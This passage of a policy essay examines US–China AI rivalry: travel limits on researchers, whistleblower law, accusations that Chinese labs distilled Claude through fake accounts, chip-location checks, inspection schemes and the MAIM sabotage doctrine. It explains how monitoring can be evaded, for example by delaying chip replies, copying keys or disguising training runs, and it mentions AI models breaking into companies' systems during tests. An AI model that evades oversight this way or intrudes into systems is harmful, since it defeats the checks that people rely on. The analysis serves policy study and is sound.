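Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information and that Washington might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at America's request. Both fears concern a rival state, so this is fairly direct evidence that rivalry restricts researchers.

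The evidence on passports is harder to interpret. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports and that these employees could not travel abroad freely. A company might do this to stop competitors from recruiting its staff. China also has older and much wider travel controls. Its state secrets law requires people who handle such secrets to get permission before going abroad, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that local authorities were collecting the passports of many schoolteachers. China therefore restricts travel for many people besides AI researchers, although the advice about the United States does single out strategic technologies.

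Beijing went further over Manus, a company whose AI agents carry out tasks such as research and data analysis. Its founders started out in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion, and Chinese officials began to review the deal. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that they had summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then told them not to leave the country. The government prohibited the purchase in April.

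Meta was partly buying the founders' skills, so letting them leave could have defeated the purpose of a review. But the restriction also showed other Chinese entrepreneurs that moving a company abroad may not free them from Beijing's control. Some may respond by leaving earlier, before they have built anything that officials want to keep.

Americans who hold security clearances must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, but AI researchers without a clearance can generally travel as they please. The United States thus relies more on controlling access to technology and prosecuting theft, while China can also restrict where people go.

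### Security gained and talent lost

Surveillance of researchers can catch a thief, deter others and show a company where its defences are weak. A researcher's background can also matter, because a foreign government can threaten relatives who live under its control. Olsen described a Chinese campaign to force people to return from abroad, in which officials took one target's elderly father to the United States to warn the son that his family would suffer if he refused.

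Suspicion of a whole nationality harms a country that relies on foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads Peking University's institute for AI. A rival that gains researchers like Zhu gets their future ideas as well as what they already know.

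The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This suggests that many who consider leaving eventually stay. The data don't cover students who never came to the United States, and they end before the restrictions of 2026.

Access controls are a better policy than broad suspicion of researchers. If a company lets only a few people copy model weights and checks every large transfer, it is protected from American thieves as well as Chinese ones. Neither these controls nor investigations into old grant forms stop people from remembering methods. Security clearances are most justified for small groups whose findings could do immediate harm, such as researchers who discover a practical way to break common encryption.

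Travel limits also make it harder for both countries to learn about each other. Researchers who meet abroad can find out whether the other side takes safety seriously, and may be able to correct exaggerated ideas of the other side's progress. If China keeps its leading researchers at home and the United States investigates researchers who maintain Chinese contacts, each government will depend more on intelligence agencies to learn what the other is doing.

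### Reporting dangers despite a duty of secrecy

Measures that stop employees from helping a foreign state can also stop them from warning the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a warning after he sent its board a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the alleged leak was a document on safety planning that he had shared with outside researchers. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

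How much an employee may disclose depends on the kind of secret. Under federal law, people can confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But many dangerous uses of AI break no law. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't cover such risks.

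Classification further limits whom employees can tell about their concerns. An employee with a clearance can go to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees, but giving the same information to a journalist or an uncleared scientist can be a crime. Employees who complain may also fear losing their clearance, and American courts rarely question the government's judgement about who should have one. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography research, some company employees would face these rules for the first time.

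Foreign employees have even more to lose. A worker on the common H-1B visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Someone already under suspicion because of their nationality may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger in other work may not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

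A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and no employment contract could waive these rights. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology, so an employee with Aschenbrenner's concerns could report them to federal officials with legal protection against retaliation. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and neither chamber had voted on it by early 2026.

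## How states watch each other's AI projects

Most governments that guard their own AI laboratories also want to know what their rivals' laboratories are doing. A state can steal a rival's knowledge to use it, monitor the rival to judge its progress, or agree with the rival that each may check the other. These three activities change a race in different ways, but one break-in can serve both theft and monitoring, since a hacker who copies a training log learns how the rival builds its models and how good they are.

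Theft brings the follower closer to the leader and makes the leader more hostile. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that both effects raise the risk of an accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the follower divided by its enmity. With a margin of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If spies halve the margin and discovering the theft raises the leader's enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

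How much a state gains by spying on a rival's AI project depends on what gives the rival its lead. Simple ideas are easiest to steal, so espionage matters most if progress comes from new ideas, and less if it comes mainly from larger models and more chips. Spies would struggle to copy an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Stealing a model's weights gives a state a finished model immediately, but doesn't show it how to build the next one.

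Monitoring can calm a state by showing that its rival is further behind than it feared, but it can also cause alarm. A satellite photograph shows the size of a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The state being watched has a similar problem, because a hacker who only wants to judge its progress looks much like one who intends theft or sabotage.

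Two states may both be willing to slow down their AI projects but not trust each other to do so. Verification can make a mutual slowdown credible by letting each state check whether the other has slowed down. It works only if the evidence arrives soon enough, because a state that cheats can build a lead before it is caught.

### Theft in simulated races

Some evidence on how states might behave comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Players act as the governments of the United States and China or as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours.

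Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common.

The evidence comes from the recollections of the three people who ran the games and wrote the paper. The players had little to lose, and the rules put them in a race from the start. The games therefore show that theft is an obvious move for people who believe they are racing, but not how often real governments would attempt it.

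### The accusations of distillation

Distillation has left more public evidence than any other form of copying between American and Chinese laboratories. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It made a larger accusation in a June letter to two senators, described in a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figures.

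| Date of accusation | Whom Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | People linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The periods in the last two rows overlap, so the totals can't simply be added. At the peak, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. A person would have to send a message every minute for 14 hours to match one account's daily total.

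Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, supported the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a user's location, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

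The U.S. agencies that accused six Chinese AI firms of model distillation think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. They also call distillation the core of these firms' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

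Other figures suggest distillation could matter a great deal for some skills and very little for others. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the initial training of its V3 model used 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion from American models would be a tiny addition. But later training needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000, mostly written by R1, to teach several smaller models to reason. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation are 20 times that number.

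The agencies' dates for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. They write that the company distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but even then the period they give ends too early. The models they say Moonshot AI distilled also include an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone may download.

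Before these accusations, DeepSeek had answered a narrower charge, that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its researchers denied this in 2025 when referees for the journal *Nature* asked about it, but they acknowledged that R1's base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Their reply doesn't address Anthropic's account data, which outsiders can't check.

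American companies also sell to some of the firms they complain about. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* in July that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as 台灣產經新聞網 reports. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing. The sales were legal because the export rules covered mainland China but not Singapore. OpenAI said it bars direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from approved places.

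Distillation is weak evidence of state espionage, because a company may copy a competitor's product simply to save money. The American response to it shows the effect of rivalry between states more clearly. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to share what they find with cloud companies, resellers and the government. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A university laboratory that runs thousands of tests overnight could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse results without knowing why.

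According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories accused of distilling Claude forwarded their customers' questions to it and passed off its answers as their own. Some of these questions contained sensitive military and government data. If that is right, an attempt to copy an American model let an American company see what users of Chinese AI were asking.

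### Following the chips

A government can also watch the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. The United States restricts their sale to China, so it wants to know whether chips sold to other countries stay there.

One way to check where an AI chip is located is to send it a coded question over the internet and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends the question and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

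The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options in the draft. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool that can indicate which country their chips are in.

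The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is slow and that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day or borrow others. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent similar concealment. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

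By 9 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that all three chip bills were in the House's final text.

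American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, helped smuggle them to China. The officials also accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. The company denies wrongdoing, and China denies the intelligence link.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. One of the three bills would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for 18 months. Another would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

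Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already treated location checks as a form of spying. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions or hidden controls, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

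### Checks on customers and training runs

Location checks on chips can't detect a Chinese company using them remotely. A developer in Shenzhen can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips pass every check because they never move. To detect this, a government needs cloud companies to find out who their customers are.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with hacking. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. The new defence bill would make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

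A third method is to make developers report large training runs. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that number. The European Union's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting a threshold ten times lower. Distillation weakens such rules, because a company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model can reach a given ability with less computing.

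| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location check | A chip far from its approved site | Customers who rent the chip remotely | Data centres abroad, mostly outside China |
| On-site audit | Missing chips and false inventories | Chips that return before an announced visit | The site's owner, and possibly its customers |
| Cloud customer check | A foreign company that rents many chips | Front companies with false papers | All foreign customers, including ordinary businesses |
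| Report of a training run | The size and date of a declared run | Secret runs, and those below the threshold | AI developers |
| Monitoring of accounts | Heavy automated use of a model | Traffic spread over many providers | Everyone who uses the model |

All of these measures except training-run reports serve mainly to keep American technology from China. The location checks would mostly monitor buyers in third countries, who are not part of any AI race. China has not agreed to any of this and gets no similar view of American projects, so the checks do not reassure it. The same devices could help enforce a treaty, but China would have to trust chips that an American company designed and that the American government wanted to track.

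### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should keep the peace by leaving their AI projects open to attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. States would have little reason to try because they would know this.

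A rival's threatened response would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as a hidden change that spoils a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to bombing the data centres or the power plants that supply them. To keep a crisis from escalating, the three writers advise governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. They think states are already in roughly this position, because big data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

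The proposal works only if states can see into each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider these projects highly visible today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips in known places. But they warn that if a better algorithm allowed training on fewer chips, a state could miss a rival's project altogether. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

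Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects must also be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the weights, yet vulnerable enough for a rival state to spy on and sabotage. This means roughly levels 3 and 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. A company that reached level 5, as many people worried about Chinese spying recommend, would undermine the deterrent.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until the attack is certain. Under MAIM, a state must strike before its rival succeeds, based on evidence that is bound to be uncertain. If both sides expect an intelligence explosion, they will fear waiting even a week too long.

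Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as moderate, because fear of sabotage would slow development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt instead, but they accept that mutual threats could be a step towards an agreement with inspections. States that already see much of each other's projects would have less to lose by letting inspectors in.

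### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspection can also make a state easier to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that to be sure a rival is complying, a state needs to see a lot of what the rival is doing, and that what it sees may help it win a war. Arms control is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to catch cheating and limited enough to be safe for the inspected side. They find evidence that this trade-off prevented agreements between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

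The third case is Iraq, which had to accept United Nations weapons inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the inspectors partly because it feared they would reveal how it protected itself, though the obstruction looked like proof that it was hiding weapons. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of his security services' buildings, and press reports in 1999 said that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

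Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between detecting violations and exposing AI programmes to attack. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an AI agreement gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 4 if it is caught. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. Suppose also that each state refuses any inspection that would give its rival more than a 40 per cent chance of crippling its AI programme in a surprise attack.

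| Level of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data only | 30% | 20% |
| Visits to data centres | 65% | 35% |
| Full access to the computers | 95% | 70% |

With these numbers, visits are enough to deter cheating, and both sides can accept them. But if developers learn to disguise a training run as ordinary work for customers, visits might catch a cheat only 40 per cent of the time. Only full access would then be enough, and neither side would allow it, so no agreement is possible even though both states would prefer one to a race.

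Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that exposure to attack keeps states from racing, while Coe and Vaynman argue that it keeps them from accepting inspectors. Both could be right, since a state that feels vulnerable may avoid an obvious bid for dominance and still refuse to show inspectors anything that would make it more vulnerable.

### Inspecting a data centre

Satellites already show where large data centres are, so inspections would reveal little new to a state planning to bomb one. Inspections could help hackers much more, for example by revealing how the network is laid out or which software controls the cooling. Access to the computers might also make it possible to copy the model weights. Verification researchers have therefore looked for ways to check what chips are doing without revealing the details.

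In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code that couldn't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and test whether they matched the record, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. A fingerprint that matched no recorded run would reveal a secret one.

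Inspectors would need to check only a small share of a country's chips. If a secret training run used 5,000 of the country's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If the run used only 500, inspectors would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance. But they can only sample chips they know exist. A state with a hidden warehouse of smuggled or domestically made chips could pass every inspection, so the method depends on a reliable count of chips, starting at the factories.

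Repeating part of a training run to check the developer's records normally requires the weights and data, which the developer wants to protect. One solution is a sealed computer that both countries have helped to build and examined beforehand. It would stay inside the data centre and report only whether the records matched. Both sides could then accept a wider range of inspections, because the computer would raise the chance of detection while revealing little to an attacker.

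*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify such agreements, so a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested by people seriously trying to break them. Whistleblowers could help sooner, though a state can make it harder for them to speak by restricting its researchers' travel and foreign contacts.

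### A channel for reporting incidents

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced after the September 2026 summit, according to Axios. The channel could let one government tell the other about an accident, but it does not by itself give either side a way to inspect anything.

Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026 American models broke into real companies' systems during tests. If one broke into a Chinese electricity company's systems, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a prompt explanation could keep it from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar channel, a hotline, in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of any nuclear accident that risked setting off a weapon.

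A state's claim that an attack was an accident is hard to check, because a state that had attacked on purpose could say the same. The other government may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it to another government. California usually gives developers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but an American official might have to explain a break-in to Beijing within hours. The channel between governments would work better if companies had to tell their own government about such incidents immediately, including those involving unreleased models.

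## How the argument from foreign rivalry can weaken regulation

AI developers could object to almost any rule, such as a duty to report incidents immediately, by arguing that it would help China overtake the United States. Officials who accept this argument too readily may end up serving the industry instead of the public.

### Theories of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that governments regulate industries only to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, two scholars of regulation, explain that he saw regulation as a product that companies acquire from the government, partly to keep out competitors. A taxi company, for instance, gains from a limit on the number of taxis.

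Suppose such a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar a year each and brings five companies $20 million each. Few customers would spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford to spend millions to keep the rule. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

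Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Another ProMarket article calls the words "as a rule" an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that a regulation can make people safer and still favour large companies. For example, drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and big firms can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

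Later writers extended the theory beyond rules that keep competitors out. Daniel Carpenter added corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review covers special interests' influence on any state intervention, including influence through threats and control of what officials know. James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its leaders or belong to the same social circles. Wei and colleagues combine these accounts and add indirect influence, such as funding the academics whom officials consult.

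Regulatory capture in frontier AI seems more likely to produce weak rules than rules that keep newcomers out. The cost of training already excludes most newcomers, so large developers have less need for a law to do it. An economist at a think tank told Wei's team that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars.

### What a race adds

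A race between states could strengthen each of these channels.

| Channel | In any industry | In a race between states |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A company says it will move abroad, which would cost jobs | The government also fears losing a strategic technology |
| Information | Officials rely on what companies tell them | Secrecy excludes the outside experts who could check it |
| Jobs | Officials and companies hire each other's staff | Few people have both the expertise and a security clearance |
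| Shared outlook | Officials admire successful companies | A company's success looks like the country's, and its critics seem to help the rival |

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that an energy shortage might force American AI developers to relocate, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports that OpenAI also threatened to move if it did not get enough government support. The institute argues that talk of an arms race makes such companies seem too big and too strategically important to fail.

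A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than legislators do. Classification and redactions add to that advantage by keeping evidence from independent scientists.

One of the experts compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible specialists have ties to the industry or want to join it. The AI Now Institute names several people who moved from technology companies or investment into the Trump administration, including Michael Kratsios, formerly of the AI company Scale AI, and David Sacks. Such officials may bring badly needed knowledge as well as their former colleagues' views.

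Technology companies appealed to patriotism to resist regulation before the current AI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing called American technology companies a key asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. Companies later used the same argument against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms, according to the AI Now Institute. Neither measure was mainly about frontier AI. The companies would probably have made the argument without a race to build AGI, but officials who believe in such a race have more reason to listen.

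Rivalry can also lead a government to act against companies' interests. Export controls closed a large market to Nvidia and Oracle, and both companies objected. The AI Now Institute therefore calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for some of the industry.

### The argument and its premises

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes several of the replies. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", warned that US state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

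The companies did want some government action. Anthropic, for example, wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. But in their submissions, OpenAI and Google both used the rivalry to argue against rules that US states might impose.

The argument has three premises:

1. The rival is close behind.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. The delay costs more security than the rules provide.

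Foreign rivalry justifies light rules if the rival is close behind, the rules would cause significant delay, and that delay would do more harm than the rules prevent. If the rival is years behind, the country has time for some delay. If the rules cause hardly any delay, the country loses little by having them. If they prevent more harm than the delay causes, the country is safer with them.

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it. He adds that the argument holds only if a country's lead lasts, since a country gains little by giving up safety for an advantage that soon disappears.

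### A close rival and a short lead

There is fairly good evidence that China is close behind the United States. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Stanford put the lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, which suggests that the gap has stayed small but has not closed.

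Yet the same evidence casts doubt on whether a lead would last. Abiri points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. If those advantages produced such a small lead, the time saved by skipping a safety test is unlikely to produce a lasting lead.

Supporters of racing can reply that the American lead may be larger than public comparisons suggest, because these leave out unreleased models. They can also reply that even a lead of a few months would be enough in an intelligence explosion.

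### How much rules slow developers

How much a rule slows a developer depends partly on when it applies. Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every four months and is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that works at the same speed. Suppose also that a law requires the American company to run a one-month safety test before each release. If the company can train its next model during the test, every model comes out one month late, and the lead falls to five months and stays there.

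If the company must wait for the result before it starts the next model, the delays add up. The first model is one month late, the second is two, and by the sixth, two and a half years later, the lead is gone. The second premise is therefore much stronger for rules that interrupt research than for rules that only delay release.

Abiri argues that good regulation can even speed up an industry, but some of his evidence is weak. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so neither shows that a company moves faster with rules than without them. A ten-month review would also last longer than the American lead in the example above.

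Abiri also cites, as early evidence from AI regulation, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth. But the question was about growth in digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. He also accepts that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and harmed small banks disproportionately.

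His evidence from China is more useful, because supporters of light regulation often claim that Chinese developers face no such constraints. China adopted binding rules for generative AI in July 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a security assessment. Yet Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones over the next two years.

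China's experience does not show that strict rules are harmless. Its final rules were softer than the draft, which had included a general licensing requirement, and most leading models later passed the assessment within weeks. Abiri treats the softening as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, so he uses the same rules as an example of both strict and lenient regulation. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so a company can continue its research while it waits to be assessed.

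### Whether delay costs more security than rules provide

The third premise draws on an old theory from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that a much stronger state rarely needs to fight, because it can get what it wants without a war and a weaker state would be foolish to attack it. People who apply this theory to AI expect the leading state to gain better intelligence, cyber weapons and military planning, and to use them to stay ahead.

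Abiri replies that a country that hurries also endangers itself. In the near term, it gives its adversaries access to better tools for disinformation and hacking. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers might deploy systems that nobody can control. Since other countries catch up within months, he concludes that a country that races accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

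The case for national safety rules is weaker when foreign developers catch up quickly. If a Chinese company will release an equally dangerous open-weight model in six months, an American rule may prevent only six months of harm. That delay is valuable if software companies use it to repair flaws before hackers have the same tool, but much less valuable if nobody has a defence to prepare.

National rules are more effective against accidents inside a country's own laboratories. A test that stops an American company from losing control of its model is worth having even if China has no such test, because it removes one possible source of disaster. Foreign rivalry is also a reason to support a rule that makes developers guard their model weights. Such a rule can protect a country's lead because it slows foreign thieves more than it slows the developers.

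The third premise may therefore be true of some rules but not others. It is most plausible for a slow licensing process that covers harmless models, and least plausible for a short test for a dangerous ability or a requirement for better security. A company that uses the rivalry argument against all of these rules has not shown that each would make the country less safe.

### The best case for light rules

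The most thorough defence of light rules, Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), does not rely on a foreign rival. It argues that legislators can't know enough to write good laws for a new technology, because much of the knowledge they need is scattered among many people and some of it does not exist until people have tried the technology. A law written too early therefore turns guesses into fixed rules. Dickinson's example is alcohol, where a century of research has not settled whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people.

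Dickinson also expects large companies to shape any AI law. Officials need the companies' expertise, and the companies can present their own practices as the right standard, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to meet it. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected the same motive. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and liability for harm, which courts can adapt case by case.

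This is a good argument against detailed rules for technology that changes every few months. It works less well for catastrophic risks, because courts mostly act after the harm is done. A company could not pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Victims would also need evidence, which companies and governments may be keeping secret.

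Officials still intervene in the industry when there are few laws. The US government reviews new models in secret and decides which customers get early access, although Congress has passed no law setting out such a process. Dickinson similarly warns that when formal rule-making becomes too slow, agencies turn to informal guidance and enforcement, which the public can't easily check. A short, public law might leave less room for favouritism than no law.

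### What studies of industry influence found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, and none belonged to a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
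|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and the experts discussed using rules to limit competition in only three interviews. But most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei's team warns against concluding that it has while the debate continues.

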